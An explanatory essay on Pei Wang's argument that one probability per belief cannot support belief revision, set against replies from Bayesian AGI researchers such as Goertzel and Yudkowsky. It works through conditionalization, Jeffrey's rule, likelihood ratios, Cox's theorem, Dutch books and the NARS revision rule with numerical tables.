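# Pei Wang's "The Limitation of Bayesianism" and the replies of Bayesian AGI researchers

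## What is the dispute about, and who took part?

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, published "The Limitation of Bayesianism" in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2004. The paper is about how a reasoning system should store uncertain beliefs if it must keep correcting them. The standard Bayesian answer is to give each belief a probability and recalculate the probabilities as evidence arrives. Wang argued that one probability per belief is not enough, because it doesn't record what it is based on, and a system needs that record when old and new evidence disagree. By then he had spent more than a decade working on a rival design, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which stores two numbers with each belief.

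Wang's critics came mainly from the small community working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with general-purpose intelligence rather than skill at one task. Ben Goertzel, Wang's former colleague, built a reasoning system on probability theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky defended probability theory as the standard of rational belief. Much of the argument took place by email, and it covered much that was not in the paper.

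### The probability theory at issue

Suppose a program has to identify a bird from other people's reports, using just two basic statements, "the bird is a swan" and "the bird is white". The program can consider only these statements and those formed by combining them with "and", "or" and "not". This set of statements is its proposition space. A statement about the bird's age lies outside the space, so the program assigns it no probability, not even a low one.

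A probability distribution gives each statement in the space a number between 0 and 1. Here, four numbers determine the whole distribution, one for each way the two basic statements can turn out. The four must sum to 1, and the probability of any other statement is the total for the cases in which it is true. The distribution the program starts with is its prior. The table shows a made-up prior and the result of applying each of two learning rules to it.

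| Case | Prior | After a firm report of "white" | After a glimpse at dusk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swan, white | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Swan, not white | 0.06 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Other bird, white | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Other bird, not white | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Swan of any colour | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Wang's *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a 1993 conference paper put online in 2013, lists the usual sources of a prior: statistics, personal estimates, and general principles such as indifference, which means treating cases alike when nothing favours one over another. Bayesians disagree about how freely a prior may be chosen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias. Depending on their prior, someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black,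 may become more or less confident that the next one will be black, and both reactions are consistent with the basic Bayesian rules.

Now a reliable observer reports that the bird is white. The rule for this case is conditionalization: on learning that a statement A is true, replace the probability of every statement x by its former probability given A. In symbols,

P(x|A) = P(x and A) / P(A), provided P(A) is above zero.

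The encyclopedia breaks the procedure into steps, which can be followed in the table. First the program sets the probability of every case that conflicts with the report to zero. Then it divides the remaining probabilities by 0.40, the old probability of "white", so that they sum to 1. The probability of a swan rises from 0.30 to 0.24/0.40 = 0.60. White swans are still one and a half times as probable as other white birds, because the report of "white" fits both equally well.

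Often the evidence is shakier than that. Say the observer caught only a glimpse at dusk, and the program should now give "white" a probability of 0.8. Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, handles evidence that moves a statement A to a new probability m short of certainty:

new P(x) = P(x|A) × m + P(x|not A) × (1 − m).

The probability of a swan given "white" is 0.60, as before, and given "not white" it is 0.06/0.60 = 0.10. So the new probability of a swan is 0.60 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.50. The rule assumes that the glimpse changes the probability of "white" but not the probability of a swan given "white" or given "not white". When m = 1, the second term is zero and the rule is the same as conditionalization. Wang emphasized that the program's earlier probability for "white", 0.40, has no influence on its new one. If it had been 0.10 or 0.70, the glimpse would still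 have set it to 0.8.

Definitions of Bayesianism vary. The philosophical version in Easwaran's *Bayesianism II* (2011) holds that degrees of belief matter, that they obey the axioms of probability, and that rational people change them by standard or Jeffrey conditionalization. Wang used a narrower definition in 1993, in which a Bayesian system represents its current knowledge as a probability distribution on a proposition space and learns by conditionalization. He treated Jeffrey's rule separately, as a repair that he argued also fails. A Bayesian can therefore object that Wang criticizes only part of the Bayesian tradition.

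### Wang's two claims

Wang made a narrow claim about belief revision and a wide one about the foundations of AI, and readers have often run them together.

Wang (2004) ends the abstract of *The limitation of Bayesianism* with a narrow claim, that assigning a probability to each belief is not enough in a belief system that needs revision. He uses "revision" as a technical term for combining old and new evidence about the same statement so that both count, rather than letting the newer opinion overwrite the older. He blames the neglect of this problem on a confusion between the explicit condition of a probability (the A in P(x|A)) and its implicit condition, the background knowledge from which someone set up the whole distribution. The claim is not specific to machines and does not depend on how fast the system computes.

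The wide claim, which Wang developed over many publications, is that probability theory is the wrong foundation for a general intelligence. In his catalogue, *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, he lists it separately from the claim of the 2004 article, which he describes as showing that "Bayesianism has no general rule to revise beliefs". He describes a different paper, "Issues in Applying Probability Theory to AGI", as explaining why probability theory cannot provide a foundation for AGI. He wrote that paper for a 2013 workshop in Beijing called "Probability Theory or Not?".

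Behind the wide claim stands the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, or AIKR. Wang, in *NARS*, a set of slides introducing his project, gives it three parts:

- The system relies on finite processing capacity.
- It works in real time, so that it cannot put off answering until it has finished every relevant calculation.
- It is open to unexpected tasks, including ones its designer never had in mind.

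Wang thinks all three conditions apply to a mind, although at least the last does not apply to a weather model or a chess program, whose builders know what sort of question it will face. In the same slides he defines intelligence as a system's capability to adapt to its environment and to work with insufficient knowledge and resources, which makes AIKR part of the definition. He concludes that such a system cannot guarantee a correct or an optimal answer, and that its reasoning can be valid only relative to the knowledge and resources it has. But a researcher who instead defines intelligence as success at reaching goals can accept all three conditions as facts about real machines and still deny that they determine which logic a machine should use.

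Openness is the main connection between the two claims. In March 2025 Clément Michaud, who had read the 2004 article, asked Wang in *Attempt to overcome difficulties with implicit knowledge in Bayesian updates?* on the NARS discussion forum whether a worry he had about unknown outcomes was the same problem. Wang agreed that it was connected. He wrote that if a die turns out to have a seventh face, there is no easy way to adjust the old distribution locally, so someone has to define a new one. He gave language as a more realistic example. The English alphabet is fixed, but the vocabulary is not, so a distribution over all words would need redefining as usage changed. Michaud also asked whether there was a mathematical solution independent of NARS. Wang saw no alternative to a NARS-like solution, which gives up the single consistent distribution and lets each belief have its own evidence and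 degree of support, expressed as two numbers.

Still, a person can accept one claim and reject the other, as Goertzel came close to doing. In *what is probability?*, a January 2007 message to a different list, extropy-chat, he wrote that single-number probabilities are not necessarily the best description of a system's degree of belief. His own AI system used what he called indefinite probabilities. Each has four numbers, L, U, N and b, and means that after N more observations, the system's estimate of the probability will lie between L and U with probability b. For example, the estimate might have a 0.95 probability of lying between 0.7 and 0.9 after 20 more observations. These four numbers serve a similar purpose to the two Wang wanted, since a wide interval marks a belief that new evidence could easily change. But the method uses only ordinary probability, so Goertzel could accept much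 of Wang's narrow claim without conceding any of the wide one.

### From conference paper to journal article

The argument predates the AGI community that later debated it. Wang wrote his master's thesis at Peking University in 1986 on a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty, and in 1991 he joined the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition at Indiana University. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he presented "Belief Revision in Probability Theory" at the Ninth Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in Washington in July 1993 (proceedings, pp. 519–526).

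That paper already makes the main argument of the 2004 article. Wang separated explicit from implicit conditions, argued that neither Bayes' theorem nor Jeffrey's rule can serve as a general rule of revision, and concluded that a single number is not informative enough. He named as his opponents Peter Cheeseman and Judea Pearl, who had defended probability during the 1980s as the right tool for uncertain reasoning in AI. He ended with a worked example from an early version of NARS, in which the system weighs doves and swans against penguins to judge whether birds fly.

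Wang received his doctorate from Indiana in 1995 with a dissertation on NARS. *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001), written for a symposium on imprecise probabilities, explains the second of the two NARS numbers, confidence. It measures how much evidence the system has, and so how stable the first number is likely to be. The journal version of his critique, *The limitation of Bayesianism*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2004 (volume 158, pages 97 to 106) and reaches the same conclusion as his 1993 paper. Its references include philosophers' work on the same rules, such as Henry Kyburg's comparison of Bayesian and non-Bayesian ways of updating on evidence and Zoltan Domotor's study of Jeffrey's rule and its relatives.

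### The participants and the mailing list

Wang and Goertzel were former colleagues. Goertzel co-founded Intelligenesis, a New York company, later renamed Webmind, that set out to build a general AI. Wang joined it in April 1998 as a senior software engineer, became director of artificial intelligence in January 1999 and director of research a year later, and left in April 2001. He moved to Temple University that July. Goertzel went on to a new system, Novamente, and with colleagues developed the reasoning method now called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). Like NARS, PLN reasons with statements that link one term to another, such as "swans are birds", but it takes its rules from probability theory. Despite their disagreement, Wang and Goertzel edited several volumes on AGI together, starting in 2007 and including the proceedings of the first AGI conference in 2008.

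Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He was stricter about probability theory than Goertzel, and the two argued about it in September 2005 while discussing Hempel's paradox, the puzzle of whether seeing a green apple supports the statement that all ravens are black. Goertzel explained that he had designed probabilistic term logic, the forerunner of PLN, to put probabilistic ideas in a form convenient for AGI, and had not meant to contradict probability theory. In *Hempel's Paradox* (2005), Yudkowsky replied that conventional probability theory "got that way for a reason", because fundamental proofs show that anyone who wants to be consistent has to do it that way. He then discussed the odds at which Goertzel's system would buy and sell bets.

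One of the best-known arguments for probability as a norm uses bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with an agent who is 75% confident in a statement and 30% confident in its negation, which adds up to more than 100%. If the agent treats its confidence as a fair price, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the statement is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. It spends $105 and gets back $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The argument bears on how an agent's beliefs must fit together. Wang's narrow claim concerns what a system should remember about a belief, and the argument does not by itself show that a single number records all of it.

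The September 2005 exchange took place on SL4, a list for discussing advanced AI and the far future, and was about Goertzel's system rather than Wang's. Wang's position came up more often on the AGI mailing list, which the non-profit Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute sponsored. The same institute held an AGI workshop in Washington in May 2006, with Wang on the organising committee. Professional researchers, programmers and interested amateurs wrote to the list. In the extracts preserved as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, one subscriber estimates how much computing power AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, would need in practice, and another tries to list every serious AGI project.

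On that list, Goertzel, Yudkowsky and others debated whether a machine short of computing power should still reason by probability, whether theorems such as Cox's require it to, and whether someone could rebuild NARS inside probability theory. Their messages mostly address Wang's general position, which they knew from NARS, his other papers and, in Goertzel's case, years of daily work with him. Few respond to the 2004 article, and their arguments apply mainly to the wide claim. Michaud's 2025 question does refer to the article, but he wrote as a sympathetic reader, not a Bayesian critic.

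## Why did Wang think one probability per belief is not enough?

A program can't correctly combine two probabilities for the same belief unless it knows how much evidence is behind each and whether that evidence overlaps. Suppose one naturalist estimates the share of birds that can fly at 0.9 and another estimates it at 0.5. If the first looked at 1,000 birds and the second at 4 others, then 902 of the 1,004 birds fly, and the combined figure is about 0.90. If the first looked at 10 birds and the second at 1,000 others, the combined figure is 509/1,010, or about 0.50. If the second only looked again at 4 of the first one's 1,000 birds, the figure stays at 0.9, because those birds have already been counted.

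Wang stated the core of the argument in general terms in 1993. When two bodies of evidence support different values for a statement, the combined value depends on how the bodies of evidence are related, as well as on the two values. Quite different evidence can lead to the same value, so nobody can work back from the value to the evidence. In *Formalization of Evidence*, Wang (2011) argued that any system open to new evidence needs at least two numbers per belief.

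A Bayesian would naturally answer that a sensible program conditions on the evidence itself rather than combining bare probabilities. Wang spends most of the 1993 paper arguing that conditioning is not enough.

### Explicit and implicit conditions

The designer of the swan-spotting program had some reason for giving "swan" a prior probability of 0.30, perhaps a count at a local lake or just a guess. That reason is part of the prior's implicit condition. An explicit condition, such as "white" in P(swan|white), belongs to the proposition space and has its own probability. The whole distribution depends on the implicit condition, but the program may contain no statement about it.

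The program can use Bayes' theorem to derive a new conclusion from existing ones, which Wang calls propagation, or to change a belief. It can calculate P(swan|white) = 0.60 before anyone has seen the bird, because the calculation only shows how probable a swan would be if the bird were white. The probability of a swan stays at 0.30 until the program learns that the bird is white and adopts 0.60 as the new value. "White" then becomes part of the implicit condition behind every probability in the program.

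Conditionalization turns explicit conditions into implicit ones. Wang argued that a designer can put some things into the prior at the start that can't be added later this way, because Bayes' theorem places three requirements on new evidence that background knowledge need not meet.

| What Bayes' theorem requires of new evidence | What background knowledge may include |
| --- | --- |
| It is simply true or false | Statistics and personal estimates, such as "about 90% of the swans here are white" |
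| It is in the proposition space | Related facts from outside the space, such as "Tweety is a bird and cannot fly" when the space contains "birds can fly" but nothing about Tweety |
| Its prior probability is above zero | Statements to which one source would give a probability of zero and another source would not |

A designer who knows about Tweety in advance can take it into account when choosing the prior, but a program that is told about Tweety a day later may have no way to use the information. Wang thought it reasonable to expect a system to be able to learn later whatever its designer could have told it at the start, since otherwise it could never repair faults in its original knowledge.

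He also pointed out that a program with a finite proposition space can learn fewer than half as many things by conditionalization as there are statements in the space. The limit is even lower for the swan program, because each informative report rules out at least one of its four cases. After three such reports, it gives every statement it can express a probability of 0 or 1.

Bayesians have standard ways around some of this. They can avoid giving a probability of zero to anything that might turn out true. They can put reports into the space, so that the program conditions on "the observer called the bird white", which is definitely true even if the observer was mistaken. They can also include statements about proportions, so that the program can reason about statistics. These measures largely answer the complaint that evidence must be true or false. But the designer still has to foresee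 each kind of report and decide how probable it would be if the bird were white and if it were not. Unforeseen evidence remains a serious difficulty, and the most important one for a system meant to handle unexpected tasks.

Jeffrey, a Bayesian, also did not think conditionalization always applies. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, he held that conditionalizing on a statement is the right way to change one's probabilities only if one now fully believes the statement and its relevance to every other statement is the same as before.

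### Revision and updating

Jeffrey's rule still requires the evidence to concern a statement in the space. Wang also objected that the rule ignores the statement's old probability when setting the new one. If the program gives "white" a probability of 0.8 and a glimpse at dusk leads it to set the value at 0.3, the new probability is 0.3 no matter how much evidence had supported the 0.8.

Wang therefore counted this as updating, not revision. He accepted that updating is sometimes appropriate, but thought it unusual for one piece of evidence to suppress another completely. People normally adjust an opinion when they meet contrary evidence rather than abandon it.

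But Bayesians can also describe a glimpse by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting such a glimpse if the bird is white divided by the probability of getting it if the bird is not white. Suppose the ratio is 1/4 and the prior probability of "white" is 0.8, which means odds of 4 to 1 in favour. Multiplying the odds by 1/4 gives 1 to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for other priors.

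| Prior for "white" | Jeffrey's rule, new value set at 0.3 | Evidence with likelihood ratio 1/4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.83 |

The prior still matters when evidence is expressed as a likelihood ratio. Halpern and Pucella built a formal logic on this idea in *A Logic for Reasoning about Evidence* (2004), treating evidence as a function from beliefs held before an observation to beliefs held after it.

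Peter Cheeseman and Nils Nilsson had suggested representing an uncertain observation by an unspecified "virtual" proposition V, stipulating that the probability of "white" given V is m, and then conditioning on V. Wang showed that this gives the same result as Jeffrey's rule, as long as V affects the other statements only through "white". The likelihood-ratio method, which Judea Pearl and David Heckerman had used, also amounts to conditioning on a virtual proposition, so Wang concluded that it is an updating rule too.

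That conclusion doesn't follow, because by Wang's definition updating disregards the previous opinion, and the last column of the table depends on it in every row. In Cheeseman and Nilsson's version, the prior for "white" drops out because they stipulate the final probability directly, whereas Pearl and Heckerman stipulate only the strength of the evidence. Both methods use a virtual proposition, so using one doesn't make a method a form of updating.

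A more modest version of Wang's point does hold. To update on someone's opinion, the program needs a likelihood ratio, and a bare opinion doesn't contain one. Suppose a colleague who has seen the bird separately tells the program only that her probability for "white" is 0.3. If she started from 0.5, her evidence had a likelihood ratio of 3/7, and the program should lower its own probability from 0.8 to about 0.63. If she started from 0.8, the ratio was 3/28, and the program should go down to 0.3. To use her opinion properly, the program needs to know something about how she reached it.

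### The Bayesian reply

The likelihood-ratio method also doesn't account for how much evidence supports the prior. That is fine for a question about one bird, but not for a question about a general tendency. Suppose one coin has never been tossed and another has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both, but a run of heads should change the program's estimate far more for the untossed coin. Wang observed that a probability near 0.5 may mean that a system has very little evidence, or that it has a lot and the evidence is evenly balanced.

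The main Bayesian reply is that the missing information is in the joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of outcomes, not just to each outcome. The figures below assume that before any tosses the program treated every possible bias of each coin as equally likely.

| | New coin | Coin tossed 1,000 times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next toss is heads | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Next two tosses are both heads | 0.333 | 0.250 |
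| A toss is heads, after one more head | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| A toss is heads, after ten more heads in a row | 0.917 | 0.505 |

The coins look the same in the first row and different in the second, before either has been tossed again. Pearl turned this difference into a measure of confidence, which Wang describes in his paper. It is based on the spread of values the belief could take after the program learns more, with each case weighted by its current probability. The narrower the spread, the more confident the program is. After ten more tosses, the probability of heads could be anywhere from 0.083 to 0.917 for the new coin, but only from 0.495 to 0.505 for the other.

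This reply succeeds for the coins. A system that stored only one probability per statement would be unable to tell the coins apart. But a Bayesian system also stores how statements bear on each other, so the claim that one probability per belief is not enough doesn't by itself count against it.

According to Wang, Cheeseman made a related reply that a single value and a density function (a curve showing how plausible each possible bias is) lead to the same decisions, and that the standard deviation can show how far expectations might change. Wang agreed to some extent about decisions but rejected the use of the standard deviation. He argued that if every test of a statement gives the same result, the standard deviation of the results is zero however many tests there have been, although our confidence should grow with each test.

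Wang's arithmetic is right, but it applies to the spread of the results. The density function has its own standard deviation, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. If all biases are again assumed equally likely at the start, this standard deviation is 0.24 after one head in one toss, 0.08 after ten heads in ten tosses and 0.01 after a hundred heads in a hundred tosses. If Cheeseman meant the standard deviation of the density, as the comparison with a single value suggests, Wang's counterexample doesn't apply to his claim.

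Wang gave different reasons in 2001 for rejecting second-order probability, which assigns probabilities to probabilities. One was that it seems to presuppose a true probability that the system is trying to estimate, and an open system can't know that an observed frequency will ever settle down. The other was that if the second-order probability is itself an estimate, it seems to need a third-order one, and so on. Neither is a strong objection to the coin table, because every row gives expectations about tosses, and a program can hold these without believing in a true bias or treating them as estimates of anything further.

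Wang has a better answer to Pearl, which is that Pearl's measure covers only future evidence that the system can already express as an explicit condition, and misses ignorance about the implicit condition. Suppose a second program has the same distribution for the well-tested coin, but its designer took the figures from the manufacturer's specifications rather than from the 1,000 tosses. Someone then discovers that the person who recorded the tosses made them up. The first program should go back to treating the coin as new, and the second should change nothing. But if neither space contains a statement about the record, nothing in the programs' distributions could make them respond differently.

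A Bayesian can reply that the space should have included the reliability of the record from the start. That is true for this coin, but Wang thought a designer could not do the same for everything a general intelligence might come across. He accepted that the Bayesian approach works in domains where the background knowledge will never need correcting, or where newer information can always replace older information, but he regarded such domains as exceptions.

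### How NARS revises a belief

Rejecting a single probability distribution doesn't require adopting NARS. *Probabilistic Belief Change* (Voorbraak, 2013) uses partially determined probability functions, which can represent ignorance as well as uncertainty. Wang mentioned Dempster–Shafer theory, probability intervals and higher-order probability as other approaches that use more than one number.

NARS gives each belief two numbers, frequency and confidence. Frequency, f, is the share of the evidence that is positive. Confidence, c, is n/(n + k), where n is the amount of evidence and k is a constant that Wang explains as how far into the future the system looks. Suppose a system has seen ten crows, nine of them black, and k = 1, so it looks one crow ahead. Its frequency for "crows are black" is 0.9 and its confidence is 10/11. After one more crow, the frequency will be either 9/11 or 10/11.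 The width of that range is 1/11, which equals 1 − c.

Wang points out in his course notes, *Measurements of Uncertainty*, that high confidence doesn't mean the frequency is close to some true probability. The idea of measuring the amount of evidence separately from its balance predates AI. Wang quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way gives it a more substantial basis.

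When NARS has two beliefs about the same statement that come from separate evidence, it adds the amounts of evidence together. The rule first converts each confidence into a weight and then takes a weighted average of the frequencies:

w = c / (1 − c)

f = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

c = (w₁ + w₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + 1)

The weight w is the amount of evidence measured in units of k, or n/k.

Wang's 1993 example uses k = 2. A user tells the system that about 90% of doves fly and that doves are birds, both with confidence 0.9. The system concludes by induction that birds fly, with frequency 0.9 and confidence 0.288. The confidence is low because doves are just one kind of bird, which the induction rule counts as 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of a piece of evidence, and 0.81/(0.81 + 2) = 0.288. The user then gives the same figures for swans, and finally says that no penguin flies.

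| Basis for "birds fly" | Frequency | Confidence | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doves | 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| Swans | 0.9 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| Doves and swans, merged | 0.9 | 0.447 | 0.810 |
| Penguins | 0 | 0.288 | 0.405 |
| All three, merged | 0.6 | 0.548 | 1.215 |

In the last step the frequency is (0.810 × 0.9 + 0.405 × 0)/1.215 = 0.6, and the confidence is 1.215/2.215 = 0.548. (Wang truncates confidence values to three decimal places.) The penguins lower the frequency without erasing what the system learned from doves and swans. They also raise the confidence, even though they contradict the earlier evidence, because the belief is now based on more evidence. The order in which the evidence arrives doesn't affect the result, whereas under pure updating the frequency would have ended at 0 if the penguins came last and at 0.9 if the doves did.

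The final 0.6 is an average over three kinds of bird. Penguins count as much as doves, however many of each there are, so 0.6 does not estimate the share of the world's birds that can fly. The example illustrates how NARS tallies evidence and does not test how well it predicts.

When NARS makes a choice, it also reduces its two numbers to one, which Wang calls expectation and defines as e = c(f − 1/2) + 1/2. For the new coin c is 0, and for the well-tested coin f is 0.5, so the expectation is 0.5 in both cases. NARS would therefore bet the same way on both coins, which fits Cheeseman's point about decisions. The second number matters when new evidence comes in.

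To revise its beliefs, NARS needs to know which evidence each one came from, as well as its two numbers. The beliefs from doves and from swans have identical values, and NARS may merge them only because they come from different evidence. If both had come from the same doves, merging would count those doves twice. To prevent this, NARS gives every incoming statement a serial number and attaches to each conclusion a list of the serial numbers it came from (Wang, 1995, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System*). It merges two beliefs only if their lists have no number in common, and otherwise keeps the one with the higher confidence. Because memory is limited, NARS cuts the lists off at a fixed length, so it can miss an overlap further back and count some evidence twice. Wang accepted this as a reasonable compromise for a system with limited resources.

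The serial numbers would also help in the case of the invented coin tosses, because they record where each belief came from. A belief based on the tosses and one based on the manufacturer's specifications could have the same frequency and confidence, so those two numbers would be no more help than a probability distribution in deciding which belief to give up. Wang's argument supports keeping a record of sources at least as strongly as it supports adding a second number.

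## Must a machine with limited knowledge and computing power reason by probability?

The Bayesians on the mailing lists mostly relied on an argument more general than anything in Wang's 2004 article. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose degrees of belief meet certain standards of consistency must follow the rules of probability. The argument adds that a machine too slow to follow the rules exactly should come as close as it can. This step seems natural, but nobody has proved it, and most of the dispute was about it.

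### The arguments from consistency

The physicist Richard Cox published his theorem in 1946. He started with plausibilities, which are degrees of belief expressed as real numbers but not necessarily probabilities. He assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B given A, and that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A. He also required that two ways of working out the same plausibility always give the same answer.

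This rules out many methods that look reasonable. Suppose a program assigns a plausibility of 0.9 to A, 0.5 to B assuming A, and 0.1 to C assuming both. If it averages them, "(A and B) and C" comes to 0.4, while "A and (B and C)" comes to 0.6, although they are the same statement. Multiplying gives 0.045 either way. Taking the smaller number also passes this test, but it breaks another usual condition, that raising either of two positive numbers should raise the result. Given a few more technical conditions, every remaining rule is equivalent to multiplying the numbers after rescaling them, and the rescaled numbers obey the axioms of probability.

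The Dutch book argument, which Bruno de Finetti developed, derives the same axioms from betting. As in the earlier example of the agent that loses $5, the agent uses its degrees of belief as prices and takes either side of any bet offered at those prices. Someone can put together a set of bets on which the agent is certain to lose money if and only if the prices break the axioms.

Goertzel once gave the AGI list an example of how this happens. A system learns that, for a person picked at random, P(male) = 0.5, P(young|male) = 0.4 and P(young) = 0.1. The first two figures imply that 20% of people are young men, but the third implies that only 10% of people are young. If the system uses these numbers as prices, it will pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the person is a young man, and charge $10 for a ticket worth $100 if the person is young.

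| Person picked | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | System's total, including prices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young man | +$100 | −$100 | −$10 |
| Young woman | $0 | −$100 | −$110 |
| Anyone not young | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

In *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2013) points out that these proofs show that violating the axioms of probability is irrational, not that it is suboptimal. Every real machine with many beliefs probably violates the axioms, and the proofs alone don't rank the machines that do.

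### Yudkowsky's argument in 2005

In the SL4 discussion of Hempel's paradox in September 2005, Goertzel had at first thought that his term logic and standard probability theory gave different answers and that probability theory was wrong, but he then found that they agreed. Yudkowsky was bothered less by the mistake than by Goertzel's lack of alarm, because he thought a large disagreement with probability theory should have made Goertzel recheck his own mathematics immediately. As an example from his own work, he described a complicated formula that a colleague, Michael Wilson, had shown him. Yudkowsky could tell that it was wrong because, according to probability theory, the premises weren't enough to determine the result, and the error was that Wilson had divided by zero.

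Yudkowsky also considered what would happen if Goertzel's system, Novamente, used two numbers as a lower and an upper price, buying bets below one and selling them above the other. Nobody could then make a Dutch book against it, as long as each range included the correct Bayesian value. But the system would turn down some certain profits. Suppose its range is 0.4 to 0.6 for both "the bird is white" and "the bird is not white". Someone offers it two tickets for $45 each, one for each statement, that pay $100 if the statement is true. Judging the tickets one at a time, the system refuses both, although together they cost $90 and are sure to pay $100. Yudkowsky described these missed profits as a tradeoff for using less computing power.

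Goertzel complained that probability theory gives little help with much of what a mind has to do, such as dividing up its attention, forming new concepts and deciding which inferences to try. He accepted that a designer could do all this consistently with probability theory, but only by adding a lot that the theory doesn't suggest. Yudkowsky answered that Goertzel was treating the theory as a library of algorithms when it was a "sanity check". He said designers could use any fast method if they compared its results with the Bayesian ones and treated a large gap as a sign of error.

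On this view a machine doesn't have to calculate with probabilities, so the two men disagreed less than the tone of the messages suggests. The check is also limited because the exact Bayesian price depends on the prior, and two programs with different priors can both be perfectly consistent. Yudkowsky didn't discuss this in that message and wrote as if there were only one such price.

### The AGI list exchange of 2007

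On 1 January 2007, Ben Goertzel wrote on extropy-chat that no mind with severely limited resources could fully satisfy Cox's third assumption, the consistency requirement. He thought a partly rational individual's beliefs would partly obey the laws of probability.

Around early 2007, he posed this on the AGI list as a research question, asking whether someone could show that, among all systems with a given amount of resources, the most intelligent is the one whose reasoning most closely approximates probability theory.

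Yudkowsky replied that a mind that works with probabilities is not automatically the best use of limited computing power, and that writing one would make sense only in rare circumstances. He used Sudoku puzzles to illustrate that the right program depends on what the programmer already knows.

| What the programmer knows about the task | The sensible program |
| --- | --- |
| The exact puzzle and its solution | One that prints the solution |
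| That it will be a Sudoku puzzle | A specialized Sudoku solver |
| That it will have a known statistical structure | One that carries out a fixed probability calculation |
| Only part of the structure of the environment | Possibly a general mind that reasons by probability |

The last row describes the case that matters for general intelligence. Yudkowsky's intuition was that a probability-processing mind makes sense when the programmer can identify some of the environment's structure, is very uncertain about the rest, and believes the rest is not just random noise. The programmer needs the known part to connect whatever the program discovers to a goal. For example, someone who had no way to identify a starving child couldn't write a program with the goal of feeding starving children.

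He admitted that he could neither state this precisely nor prove it. He had tried in 2006, but concluded that the justification would need a fairly sophisticated reasoning system, parts of which he didn't yet know how to specify, so he put the problem aside. He suggested that researchers start with easier cases by calculating how useful standard uninformative priors are on plausible problems. They could then move on to causal networks whose structure the programmer doesn't know, and perhaps eventually to some kinds of arbitrary machine.

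Even the strictest Bayesian in the debate thus conceded that Cox's theorem and the Dutch book argument had not settled how to build a machine with limited resources. But he still judged each program in the table by how useful the programmer could expect it to be, given the programmer's uncertainty. Although the Sudoku solver contains no probabilities, the programmer writes it because of a judgment about what problems it is likely to face. Goertzel's conjecture may therefore hold if "approximates probability theory" describes how a system behaves, not what it calculates internally.

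Goertzel kept working on the question and presented a paper deriving probability theory from assumptions of approximate consistency at the 2013 workshop "Probability Theory or Not?", listed on the AGI Conference's *Workshops* page.

### Wang's case against probability as the standard

Wang didn't think a machine working under AIKR, his assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources, should try to approximate probability theory. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), he argued that traditional models of rationality assume that knowledge or resources are in some way sufficient. He held that minor revisions can't adapt these models to a system where both are insufficient, so researchers need to develop new ones from scratch. In the *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, tried to treat all AGI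 designs together. Wang replied that NARS does not approximate AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, and that AIXI isn't intelligent by his definition because it ignores AIKR.

Wang (2004) gives his reasons for working outside probability theory in *Rigid Flexibility*, a draft of his book on NARS. Each belief in NARS has its own body of evidence. Beliefs from different sources may contradict each other, and the system usually has no time to adjust all the others when a new one arrives. Suppose NARS infers "swans fly" from "swans are birds" and "birds fly". If the truth values of these three beliefs were probabilities, they would belong to three different distributions, and standard probability theory provides little help with calculations across distributions.

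Wang and Hammer argue more generally, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015), that an AGI usually can't keep its beliefs consistent with a single probability distribution, however desirable that would be. They also reject AIXI's assumption that simpler hypotheses are more probable. NARS prefers a simpler hypothesis only because it takes fewer resources to work with, so simplicity influences what the system spends its time on but not how strongly it believes something.

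Openness makes the problem worse, because the Bayesian theorems apply to a given set of statements. In the 2025 discussion that Michaud started, Christopher Hong objected that some sets of possibilities hardly change. For example, everything a camera can record is some combination of positions, colours and times. Wang agreed about the raw input but replied that a system makes its decisions about patterns in the input, and the list of patterns keeps growing. He thought the standard ways around the difficulty, such as an infinite set of outcomes or a language that can describe every possible world, only make it less obvious. They do give a Bayesian a consistent theory, but a real program still has to assign probabilities to things it has not yet learned to recognize.

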